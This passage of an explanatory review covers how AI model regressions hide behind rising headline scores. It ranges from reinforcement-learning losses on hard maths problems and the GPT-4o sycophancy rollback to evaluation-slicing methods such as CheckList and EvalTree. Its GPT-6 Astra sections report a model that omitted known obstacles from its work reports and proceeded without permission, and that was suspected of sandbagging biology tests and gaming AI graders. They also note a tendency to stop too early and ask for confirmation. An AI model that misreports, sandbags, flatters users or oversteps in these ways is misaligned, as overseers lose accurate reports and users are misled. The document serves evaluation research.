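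| AceReason-Nemotron, 7 billion | 5.3 points | 0.8 points | No |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | 3.7 points | −0.1 points | No |

The limit probably did not cause the two supported losses. It still cut off 7.8% of the small base model's answers and at most 0.7% of the trained models' answers, which put the base model at a disadvantage, yet the base model scored higher.

The results for the 7-billion-parameter models are less conclusive. Wu and colleagues found net losses for models from the same two families, but they used different questions and allowed thousands of tries. A loss might therefore appear only beyond 128 tries, or only on certain kinds of question.

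### A few problems that collapse

An earlier explanation was that training sacrifices hard problems in general. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) grouped 500 mathematics problems by how often a base model solved them in 256 tries. Of the problems the base model solved one to four times, the trained model never solved 16.7% and again solved 61.1% one to four times. The researchers conclude that RLVR improves performance on easier problems at the expense of the hardest. But an unchanged model that solves a problem once in 256 tries on average has a 37% chance of never solving it in another 256, so many of these drops could be luck.

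*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (They and Zhou, 2026) gives a similar account of the cause. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and GRPO samples eight answers per group, 92% of the groups contain no correct answer. GRPO has nothing to reinforce in those groups, while updates from easier problems keep changing the same network. The model may stop producing the rare correct solution before training has sampled it often enough to strengthen it.

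In Yang's data, training affected hard problems differently. ProRL's base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 tries. After training, ProRL solved one of them in 105 of 128 tries and the other in none. The result for the first problem was consistent across the two halves of the 128 tries, with 53 and 52 successes out of 64. If the success rate on the second problem had not changed, the chance of 128 failures in a row would be less than one in a million.

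This spread can lower coverage even when average accuracy on hard problems rises. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, and therefore has a 92% chance of solving each in 256 tries. Training raises its success rate to 5% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second. Average accuracy on the pair rises from 1% to 2.5%, but average success in 256 tries falls from 92% to 50%, because the first problem can only rise from 92% to nearly 100% while the second drops from 92% to zero.

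When Yang's statistical model allowed equally hard problems to respond differently to training, it estimated an average improvement at nearly every level of difficulty. On the very hardest problems, the average could fall slightly below the base model's because some problems collapsed, meaning that the base model had solved them at least once but the trained model never did. DeepScaleR and ProRL each failed in all 128 tries on 33 of the 1,060 problems that their base model had solved at least once, or 3.1%. Since their net losses were 21 and 22 problems, they newly solved only 12 and 11, respectively. In the other models that Yang examined this way, between 1.3% and 2.1% of problems collapsed.

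Yang reports that removing these problems eliminates every crossover. At the largest budget that is true by definition, because the removed problems are exactly the ones that only the base model solved. Removing the same number of hard problems chosen without looking at the trained model's results left the crossovers in place, which is more informative. So is what the trained models wrote:

- More than 99% of the answers to the collapsed problems ended normally with a final result, so neither the token limit nor formatting was to blame.
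- A single wrong answer made up 51% to 58% of the attempts in the clean test, compared with 32% on equally hard problems that hadn't collapsed. In half of the cases it was also the base model's most common mistake.
- In an earlier test of ProRL with a limit of 16,000 tokens, 22 problems collapsed. Further sampling brought the total to 4,352 tries per problem, and 13 of them still had no correct answer.

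On nine of these problems, Yang also gave ProRL the beginning of a correct solution by the base model and let it continue. ProRL never reached the right answer from the first 128 tokens, and did so only 17% of the time from the first 4,096, which were nearly the whole solution. On one geometry problem, DeepScaleR or ProRL worked out that two regions overlapped, the step needed for the right answer, but then went back to the simpler calculation that ignored the overlap. It gave the same wrong answer in 125 of 128 attempts.

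It is less certain why these problems collapse and others don't. Yang's theory predicts that a problem is more likely to collapse when the base model's mistakes concentrate on one wrong answer than when they are spread across many. Strategies shared between problems, as in Liu's model, could also cause one problem to collapse while an equally hard one doesn't.

### Controlled runs with 4,096 tries

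Public checkpoints differ in their data, training length and starting models, so Yang also trained five versions of one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Four were trained with GRPO for 100 updates, with different group sizes or a weaker penalty for moving away from the base model. The fifth was trained to imitate written solutions (supervised fine-tuning). Yang tested all five on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 tries on the 700 hardest. Every version was almost certain to solve the other 2,300 with that many tries.

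All four GRPO versions fell behind the base model between 178 and 234 tries and still trailed it by 10 to 17 of 3,000 problems at 4,096 tries. Only the version with groups of eight had a statistically supported crossover, and the confidence bands for all four differences included zero at 4,096 tries. First-try accuracy for the version with groups of eight rose by 23 percentage points, a far larger change than the losses at 4,096 tries.

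The version trained by imitation gained 12 points at one try and never fell behind the base model. At 4,096 tries it led by 24 problems. Wu and colleagues likewise found that supervised fine-tuning maintained or extended coverage on six benchmarks, while an RLVR method reduced it on four. These results don't show that imitation is better in general, because written solutions can contain knowledge the model lacks. Kim and colleagues found that distillation extended coverage only when it added such knowledge. When they distilled only solutions to problems the base model could already solve, the model did worse on the hardest problems, as it had with RLVR.

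Yang's runs also show why performance over many tries needs to be measured directly. Predictions from 256 answers per problem got the direction of the difference at 4,096 tries wrong for two of the five versions. A problem with a success rate of one in 1,000 and one with a rate of one in 100,000 will both usually go unsolved in 256 tries, but with 4,096 tries, the chance of solving the first is 98% and the second 4%.

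### Do users need many tries to work?

Chatbot users usually read one answer to a question, so the trade benefited them in every clean comparison above. Yue and colleagues write that they use pass@k to study the limits of reasoning and "not to assess practical utility".

Coverage at large $k$ is useful mainly when something can recognise the right answer, such as unit tests for code or a program that checks proofs. If a model finds the right answer in 3 of 128 attempts, a majority vote will almost certainly discard it, but with a reliable checker one correct attempt is enough. Zhou argues that many current systems sample and check repeatedly, so a model that improves on the first try but loses rare solutions would make them less reliable. The crossovers in Yang's clean test came between 11 and 63 tries, few enough for such a system to run. A crossover near 200 tries, with a loss of 17 problems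 in 3,000, matters much less.

Whether these losses count as hidden regressions under Lin's definition depends on which capabilities the developer protects and how large a loss it tolerates. If coverage at 128 tries is protected, DeepScaleR and ProRL both have hidden regressions at a tolerance of one percentage point, but not at a tolerance of five.

Collapsed problems can also affect people who make only a few attempts. On the AIME problem that ProRL stopped solving, ten tries with the base model and a checker would have succeeded 69% of the time. People without a checker often treat agreement between answers as a sign that the shared answer is right, and training makes that sign less reliable on these problems. In Yang's controlled runs, GRPO cut the average number of different answers per problem from 18 to about 4 and raised the most common answer's share from 51% to about 84%. That answer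 is usually more likely to be right than before, but on a collapsed problem the model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer.

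## Which other abilities of language models have fallen while headline scores rose?

The losses seen when a model gets many tries at each problem occur on the kind of problem it was trained on. Reinforcement learning can also affect subjects that were not in the training data, and users of released models have complained that versions with higher test scores flatter them and write poorly. Researchers can most easily establish the cause of a loss by training a model themselves and comparing it with a copy that did not receive that training.

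### Training on one subject and testing on others

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, did this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the base model of DeepScaleR. They used GRPO to train one copy only on mathematics, one only on programming, and one only on reasoning questions from other subjects, with 40,000 problems for each. They used the same settings for all three and removed any overlap between the training problems and the tests.

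They then gave each copy 16 public tests in mathematics, programming and "knowledge-intensive reasoning", which covers medicine, law, finance and checking claims against tables. The change in accuracy over a set of tests is

$$\Delta = \frac{\sum_t n_t \,(a_t^{\text{RL}} - a_t^{\text{base}})}{\sum_t n_t} ,$$

where $a_t$ is a model's accuracy on test $t$ and $n_t$ counts its attempts there, including repeated attempts at the same problem. Every attempt counts equally. The 30 problems of AIME 2024, which each model attempted 16 times, therefore count nearly as much as the 500 problems of another mathematics test, MATH-500.

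The researchers repeated the mathematics training with DAPO, a newer algorithm, and with a different starting model. The changes are in percentage points, and all six are statistically significant.

| Starting model | Algorithm | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO | +3.13 | −1.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DAPO | +3.96 | −1.27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | GRPO | +6.47 | +1.41 |

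In the first row, a score for mathematics alone would rise and would not reflect the loss. An average over all the attempts would rise by 0.66 points if mathematics made up half of them, and would fall if it made up less than about 37%.

The figure of −1.81 is also an average. The model trained on mathematics improved at programming but got worse at knowledge-intensive questions, so its loss on those questions must have been larger than 1.81 points.

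Llama 3.2 is an exception because it also improved outside mathematics. Hu and colleagues treat it as further evidence of the same problem, since the gain in mathematics exceeds the change elsewhere by about 5 points in all three rows. That gap is a fair measure of how poorly the gains transfer. But training would make Llama more useful to someone with medical questions, if its gain outside mathematics extends to them, and would make the other two models less useful.

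The paper's explanation is that mathematics and programming both require exact notation and a fixed sequence of steps, while legal or medical questions often require judgement about incomplete information. Consistent with this, the copy trained on programming improved at programming and got significantly worse at knowledge-intensive questions.

The copy trained on the other subjects improved at mathematics, stayed about level at programming, and got significantly worse on the knowledge-intensive tests, although its training data came from that broad domain. Hu and colleagues suggest that subjects such as medicine, law and finance have too little in common for practice in one to help with another. That would explain why the copy didn't improve on these tests, but not why its scores fell.

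Token limits probably don't explain the losses. The models could write up to about 16,000 tokens per answer. In Yang's tests, a similar limit cut off far more of this base model's answers to mathematics problems than of DeepScaleR's, so part of the gain in mathematics may come from finishing more answers. If training also shortened answers in other subjects, the trained models would have finished more answers there too, yet they still lost accuracy.

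The experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning caused these falls, because the untouched copy differs only in not having had the training. But the researchers trained only one model per setting, so the experiment can't show how much the result would vary if they repeated the training. It also doesn't compare reinforcement learning with training a model to imitate written solutions to the same problems. Thede and colleagues' legal model lost robustness across languages without any reinforcement learning, so some of these falls may come from narrow training of any kind.

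### Eighteen public models

Hu and colleagues also compared each of 18 public models with the model it was trained from. They searched Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and chose reinforcement-learning models whose developers had disclosed the training data. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the domains each model was trained on and fell by 3.19 points in other domains.

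Most of the models don't show the trade-off that these two averages suggest. Only five improved significantly in their own domains and declined significantly elsewhere. Four improved on both, six scored lower on both, and two scored lower in their own domains but higher elsewhere. The remaining model barely changed.

| Model | Trained on | Own domains | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion | Mathematics | +5.40 | +1.67 |
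| STILL-3, 1.5 billion | Mathematics | +4.31 | −1.33 |
| Skywork-o1-Open, 8 billion | Mathematics, programming | +6.96 | −26.41 |
| Fino1, 8 billion | Finance | −3.84 | −27.89 |
| Absolute Zero Reasoner, 3 billion | Programming | −6.27 | +2.55 |
| Absolute Zero Reasoner, 7 billion | Programming | +30.12 | −23.31 |
| Absolute Zero Reasoner, 14 billion | Programming | +25.01 | +24.34 |

Skywork-o1-Open, Fino1 and the 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero Reasoner account for the whole average loss. The other 15 models gained an average of 1.3 points outside their own domains.

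Another summary in the same paper shows a change in the opposite direction. The odds ratio divides the odds of a right answer after training by the odds before, so a value above 1 is an improvement. Outside the training domains, 11 of the 18 models have values below 1, but the average is 1.32 because the largest Absolute Zero Reasoner has a ratio of 8.5.

Some of the biggest changes may reflect how the models wrote their answers rather than what they knew. Fino1's score on PubMedQA, a test of medical research questions, fell from 3.26% to 1.28%. The answers on that test are yes, no or maybe, so guessing should score about 33%. The marking program probably failed to recognise most answers from either version, in which case the fall is weak evidence of lost medical knowledge. Fino1's score on TabFact, a test of judging whether a table supports a claim, fell from 64% to 48%. That drop is better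 evidence of a lost ability, but 48% is slightly below what guessing would achieve, so formatting may have contributed there too.

DeepScaleR and STILL-3 make a cleaner comparison because their developers started from the same base model and trained it only on mathematics. Both improved at mathematics by similar amounts, but DeepScaleR also improved on other tasks, while STILL-3 got slightly worse at them. Whether training on mathematics weakens other abilities therefore depends on details of the data and training.

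The models trained on mathematics, programming or both gained an average of 11.08 points of accuracy in mathematics and 5.82 in programming, but lost 0.27 on knowledge-intensive questions. Their average accuracy on knowledge-intensive questions therefore barely changed, even though the group includes Skywork-o1-Open. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models also differ in their data, algorithms and settings.

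### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up reward

Outsiders can't remove one ingredient from a commercial model's training and rerun it, so they depend on what the developer discloses. OpenAI disclosed an unusual amount about the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it briefly explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), described the training and the review.

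OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024. For each update, it tested many small training changes separately, then combined them in one model and evaluated that model. The training included reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether an answer was correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The weight given to each signal affected how the finished model behaved.

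The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them was the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that are harmless on their own can add up in this way. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point less than an honest one under the main reward, and each of three changes shifts the balance by 0.4 points in favour of flattery. The honest answer still leads by 0.6 points after one change and by 0.2 after two. After all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, so training starts to favour it. Testing each change separately would not have revealed the problem.

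Before the launch, offline tests and A/B tests went well, and only some expert testers had doubts, partly about the model's tone and style. The safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user could do with the model, whereas sycophancy can harm people who use it in good faith.

The A/B tests were weaker evidence than they appeared. They measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the update had trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings. Good ratings could therefore mean that the model had become more helpful or more flattering.

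OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model. But that work was not yet part of the launch process, and the testers were not explicitly told to look for sycophancy. The scores were good but the testers were uneasy, and OpenAI chose to launch the model because users had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call".

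The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. By Sunday OpenAI clearly saw the problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

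OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. It planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models before release, and announce the known limitations of even small updates. In its first post, it promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback and to offer users a choice of personalities.

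Reinforcement learning is a likely cause of this regression, but OpenAI has not isolated its effect. The company calls its explanation an "early assessment" and is more cautious than Lambert, who says the ratings overpowered the main rewards. Neither post compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs-up reward. Neither gives a sycophancy score for the old or new version, so the size of the regression is unknown. OpenAI also suspects that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

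### GPT-5.2's writing

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 for ChatGPT Users a Week After Declaring 'Code Red'* (2025), the model scored 70.9% on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks from 44 occupations, up from 38.8% for GPT-5.1, which was released a month earlier. When someone raised the model's writing at a meeting with developers in January 2026, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, replied, "I think we just screwed that up", as Futurism reported.

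Altman said that OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another". This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's account of the worker who neglects unrewarded tasks, because the limited resource is the developers' time. With more staff, OpenAI might have improved both coding and writing, so his explanation doesn't imply that making a model better at coding in itself makes it worse at writing.

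The admission is good evidence that OpenAI was unhappy with the writing, but it doesn't show how far the writing had declined or when the decline began. Altman promised that future versions would write better than GPT-4.5, an older model, but the report gives no writing score for GPT-4.5 or GPT-5.2. He also didn't compare GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.1, the two models compared on GDPval.

Users' complaints went beyond writing and sometimes contradicted OpenAI's claims. MacRumors reported that GPT-5.2 had improved at translation and could handle contracts and other long files accurately. Mehul Gupta, a data scientist quoted by Futurism, found that it translated less well, had a flatter tone, and forgot earlier details in documents such as contracts. He blamed the difference on benchmarks that are cleaner than real documents. His review can suggest what to test, but establishing a regression would require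 giving both versions the same documents and prompts.

In his explanation, Altman did not identify reinforcement learning as the cause. A change in the training data, the system prompt or the developers' priorities could have had the same effect.

### GPT-5.5 and questions that make no sense

A headline score can also rise while another ability stays the same. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general ranking of language models, with 60 points to GPT-5.4's 57. But GPT-5.5 was no better than GPT-5.4 at recognising nonsense, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026).

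BullshitBench tests whether models point out that a question makes no sense or invent an explanation instead. Its 100 questions sound plausible but have no sensible answer, such as how a switch from tabs to spaces in a company's code will affect customer retention. GPT-5.5 pushed back about 45% of the time, roughly the same as GPT-5.4.

This result shows a lack of improvement rather than a decline. With only 100 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the test could have missed a modest change in either direction. GPT-5.5 Pro, a version that uses more computation, pushed back only about 35% of the time. OpenAI offered it alongside the standard version, so its lower score doesn't show that the company's models got worse over time.

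Another test, AA-Omniscience, rewards correct facts and penalises wrong answers. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, but also a hallucination rate of 86%, against 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model either gets wrong or declines to answer. GPT-5.5 therefore answered about 57 of every 100 questions correctly and about 37 wrongly, and declined about 6.

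This kind of score can rise a lot even if the model is no more likely to admit when it doesn't know an answer. We can compare GPT-5.5 with a hypothetical earlier model under a rule that adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented earlier model | 50 | 43 | 7 | 7 | 86% |
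| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 20 | 86% |

The score rises by 13 points only because the newer model knows more. GPT-5.5's actual gain over GPT-5.4 was similar, at 14 points, and came mostly from better recall and partly from slightly less hallucination. The Decoder calls GPT-5.5 "more like a step backward" in admitting uncertainty, which is true compared with Claude Opus 4.7 but not with GPT-5.4.

Peter Gostev, who reported the BullshitBench results, suspects that the later stages of training, which include reinforcement learning, determine how well a model resists nonsense. He presents this as speculation, and comparing finished models can't test it. He also thinks that reasoning models often use their extra time to justify a nonsensical question.

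### GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after finding regressions in it. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the model was better than earlier models at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it more often went ahead without asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within the limits of its task and preventing it from giving up too easily.

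Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, and 6.2 points higher on GDPval v2, a new internal version of GDPval. It also describes the model's writing as more direct and specific, with less filler.

Zvi Mowshowitz collected users' reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra in his newsletter, thezvi, and found that most were negative. Every, a company whose 30 staff try new models on their daily work, called the model "a real step back for writing" and said that nobody on the team had switched back to it. Altman conceded that OpenAI had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with".

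But users disagree about GPT-6.2 Astra's writing. One programmer rated it much stronger than the leading Claude models at writing clearly, and another user praised its answers as readable. People who worked on hard mathematical problems were often enthusiastic. People choose whether to post about a model, and they use it for different things, so counting their opinions can't show whether its writing got worse.

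OpenAI's own advice to developers lends some support to the complaints. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports a warning that, after longer tasks, the model may leave jargon and abbreviations from its reasoning in the final answer. The guide suggests telling the model to write for someone who hasn't followed the work. The warning confirms a weakness in the model's writing, but it doesn't establish that GPT-6 Astra wrote better.

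The same guide notes that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when it is unclear what the user wants. Every complained that the model stopped too soon when building software from start to finish. But asking first may also have helped it score 37.6% on the alignment part of GDPx, an outside benchmark, where the best earlier model scored 9.3%. Much of that gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, where it asked permission before acting and did not leak personal data. If the same tendency explains both results, it is a regression for tasks like building a website, where pausing midway is annoying, but not for tasks like sending a patient's records, where asking first is useful.

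OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the launch-day report on the model's safety tests, is better evidence of a loss than the users' impressions because it compares the model with its predecessor on the same kinds of test. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. A user may therefore believe a task is finished when it isn't. OpenAI also found that the model was less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its restrictions. In response, OpenAI changed when the model refuses high-risk requests, but thezvi judges that this only partly fixed the problem.

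A test score can fall even when the ability it measures hasn't. GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower than before on some of OpenAI's biology tests, but one outside group found large improvements in biology, and another found some gains and some losses. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised the tests and performed below its ability, which he calls sandbagging. He leaves open whether this was a conscious choice. OpenAI found more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated, but that doesn't prove it held back.

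Mowshowitz also thinks that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will score highly, even when the user wanted something else. Reinforcement learning could cause this if OpenAI used such graders to calculate rewards, since the model would learn to produce whatever they scored highly, including what they scored highly by mistake. That would be a case of Goodhart's law, but his evidence is the finished model's behavior, which isn't enough to determine how the model learned it. GPT-6.2 Astra has measured regressions in honest reporting and jailbreak resistance, and a disputed one in writing, but the evidence doesn't establish that reinforcement learning caused any of them.

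## How can an evaluation be divided so that losses show?

A loss is visible only if some slice of the evaluation isolates it. OpenAI had a test that showed GPT-6.2 Astra leaving more known obstacles out of its reports, but in April 2025 it had no test for sycophancy. Developers can choose the slices in advance, use an algorithm to find them in existing results, or search for new inputs on which the system fails.

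### Slices fixed in advance

The most direct approach is to list the skills that matter and write a separate test for each. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) presents bsuite, a collection of such tests for agents that learn from reward. Each test is a small experiment that targets one ability, such as memory or exploration, and researchers can make it harder in small steps.

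In the memory experiment, the agent sees a cue, either −1 or +1, at the first step of an episode. After that it sees only zeros and how much of the episode has passed. At the last step it has to choose the action that matches the cue, and only that choice affects the reward. An agent that can't remember the cue will be right half the time.

Osband and colleagues varied episode length from 1 to 100 steps and trained each agent for 10,000 episodes. A2C, an agent whose network carries information from one step to the next, did well on episodes of up to 30 steps but did no better than chance on longer ones. DQN, which has no such memory, learned nothing from episodes longer than one step.

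A2C's memory was limited because its training algorithm looked back over only 30 steps. A total score on a video game would show this limit less clearly, because a low score can have many causes besides poor memory. If a developer cut the 30 steps to 15 to save computation, the agent's memory would probably shrink to about 15 steps, even if other changes raised its average score.

Another bsuite experiment tests exploration. The agent crosses a grid of $N$ rows and earns a large reward only if it moves right at every step, although each move to the right carries a small penalty. Random moves succeed with probability $2^{-N}$, or about once in a million episodes when $N$ is 20. Only Bootstrapped DQN, an agent designed for exploration, scored well, but it did as badly as DQN on the memory test. Averaging the scores from the two experiments would hide this difference.

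Osband and colleagues don't claim that their suite covers most of the important issues in reinforcement learning. Like the usual Atari tests, it also trains a new agent for every experiment, so it can't show that a trained network has lost a skill.

CheckList is a similar method for language. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ask developers to fill in a grid whose rows are abilities, such as handling negation, names or the order of events. The columns are three kinds of test:

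- A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers.
- An invariance test changes the input in a way that shouldn't affect the output.
- A directional test changes the input in a way that should push the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one.

The negation test used a template with gaps for a negation, a positive verb and a thing, which produces sentences such as "I didn't love the food." Google's commercial sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive or negative, got 76.4% of these sentences wrong. In an invariance test, replacing one place name with another changed the classifier's label 20.8% of the time.

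Ribeiro and colleagues also tested two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, after training both on the same sentiment data.

| | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the standard test | 92.7% | 94.8% |
| Failures on sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| Failures when an added insult should not make the verdict more positive | 0.0% | 13.2% |

A developer who replaced BERT with RoBERTa for its higher accuracy would get a model that does much better on the negated sentences but worse on the added insults. The accuracy figures don't show either change.

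Invariance tests don't require anyone to know the right answer, so they also suit open-ended tasks. To test for sycophancy, evaluators could ask a chatbot to rate the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's. If the gap between the two ratings grew from one version to the next, the newer version would be more sycophantic by this measure. OpenAI could have run such a test before the GPT-4o update.

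In a user study, people using CheckList wrote more than twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs. But CheckList catches only failures that somebody thinks to test for. The template sentences are also artificial, so the 76.4% doesn't estimate how often Google's classifier misread real reviews.

Dividing an existing test by a recorded property, such as language, difficulty or user group, takes less work. Thede and colleagues found their legal model's loss across languages this way. Dividing results by benchmark name is less reliable. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out that one benchmark can mix several capabilities and that one capability can be spread over several benchmarks.

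Suppose each of ten benchmarks has 500 questions, 10 of which involve converting units, and a new version of a model gets 4 fewer of those 10 right. Each benchmark score falls by only 0.8 points, which a small gain on other questions would hide. Scoring the 100 unit-conversion questions as one group shows a 40-point drop in accuracy.

### Failing subgroups inside a labelled group

The score for a slice is also an average, so it can hide a loss in part of the slice. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) use the term hidden stratification for data in which a labelled group contains unrecognised subgroups. These subgroups can affect model performance and patient outcomes.

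Their clearest example is a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. They measured it by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a chest drain, and 0.77 for patients without one. A chest drain is the usual treatment for a collapsed lung, so the model did worse on untreated patients, who are in the most danger.

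A table with one row per disease would not have revealed this, because treated and untreated cases fall in the same row. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had been treated with a drain. By the break-even rule for averages, a model's overall detection rate would rise despite a 10-point fall among untreated cases if its rate among treated cases rose by just over 2.5 points.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways to find such subgroups. In one, experts write a fuller list of subgroups and label the test data accordingly. With these labels, the researchers found that a model that detected 98.1% of hip fractures overall detected only 90.0% of subtle ones. This method takes a lot of expert time and misses any subgroup the experts leave out.

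A radiologist can also look for patterns in the model's errors. This kind of review showed that many of the missed collapsed lungs had no drain. It requires no list of subgroups, but it depends on the radiologist spotting the pattern, which is harder for a rare subgroup because it produces few errors.

The researchers also had an algorithm group X-rays that had similar internal representations in the network. Among the X-rays of collapsed lungs, 17% of those in a group with many errors showed a drain, compared with 84% in a group with few. On a set of bone X-rays, however, the method barely separated the subgroups the researchers already knew about.

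*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) offers a reason such grouping can fail. Training encourages a network to ignore differences that don't matter for the diagnosis, such as small variations in how a hospital takes its images. If one of those variations causes errors, the network's internal representation may not separate the affected images from the rest. Hospital records may not help either. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that important failures don't always match the information developers have about each patient.

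### Slices found by algorithm

When the data come with many recorded properties, an algorithm can check far more combinations than a person could. Slice Finder, which Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) describe in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, defines a slice by one or more properties, such as "lives in Germany and is male". It compares the model's average loss, a measure of error, on the slice $S$ with its average loss on everyone else, $S'$. It keeps the slice if the difference is statistically significant and the effect size is large enough:

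$$\phi = \sqrt{2}\,\frac{\psi(S) - \psi(S')}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_{S'}^2}} .$$

Here $\psi$ is the average loss and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the individual losses, so an effect size of 1 means the two groups' average losses differ by about one standard deviation. The algorithm lists slices with fewer conditions first, because they are easier to understand, and then larger slices, because they affect more people. For a model that predicts income from census data, the average loss was 0.35 overall but 0.56 for people with doctorates. They made up about 400 of the 30,000 people, so their losses barely affected the overall average.

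Chung and colleagues suggest adapting the method to find regressions by replacing the single model's loss with the new model's loss minus the old model's on the same example. The search then finds slices where the new model is worse than the old one, even if the new model still does fairly well there. The search can't find a slice that depends on a property nobody recorded.

Images and free text have no columns to divide them by. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) first converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that images with similar content have similar numbers. It then groups the images by both content and the model's errors, and generates a description of each group. In 1,235 tests where the model was known to fail on a particular group of images, called a slice, Domino found the slice 36% of the time, 12 percentage points more often than earlier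 methods.

A group that looks meaningful can also mislead the people who examine it. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed groups of photographs to 15 computer-science students and asked them to describe where an object-detection model failed. The researchers then collected photographs that matched each description and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was more than 20 points below its overall accuracy on that type of object.

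| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot, another algorithm | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only Domino was significantly better than a random selection of errors. Descriptions that fitted more of the photographs in a group were no more likely to be correct. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because the algorithms look for errors. An algorithm might return the photographs of broccoli on pizza that the model got wrong and leave out those it got right, even if the model does no worse on such photographs overall.

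The description of a discovered slice is therefore a hypothesis to check on all matching examples, including those the model got right. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents a tool for this step that is meant to find every example that meets a criterion written in words.

### EvalTree, step by step

For language models, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, divide a benchmark into a tree of skills. The trunk contains every question, and each branch contains the questions that need a more specific skill. They build the tree in four stages:

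1. A language model reads each question with its reference solution and writes a phrase for the skill it requires, such as "analyzing geometric relationships using trigonometric principles".
2. Another model turns each phrase into an embedding, so that phrases with similar meanings lie close together.
3. A clustering algorithm divides the questions into between 2 and 10 groups, choosing the number that separates them best. It then divides each group in the same way, and continues until no useful division remains.
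4. A language model describes each group by summarising the descriptions of the smaller groups inside it.

The next step is to find the weak groups. The user sets a threshold, such as 60% accuracy, and EvalTree uses a statistical test to check whether the model's accuracy on each group is significantly below it. EvalTree reports a group only if accuracy is significantly below the threshold on that group and on all its larger subgroups.

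Suppose a model correctly answers 80 of 100 questions on basic operations and 20 of 100 on abstract algebra, so it scores 50% on algebra overall. Algebra as a whole is below the threshold but basic operations are not, so EvalTree moves down a level and considers abstract algebra by itself. It therefore avoids reporting that the model is weak at algebra when it is weak at only one part of it. Very small groups rarely count as weaknesses. With the default settings, a model would have to get every question wrong in a group of five to fall significantly below 60%.

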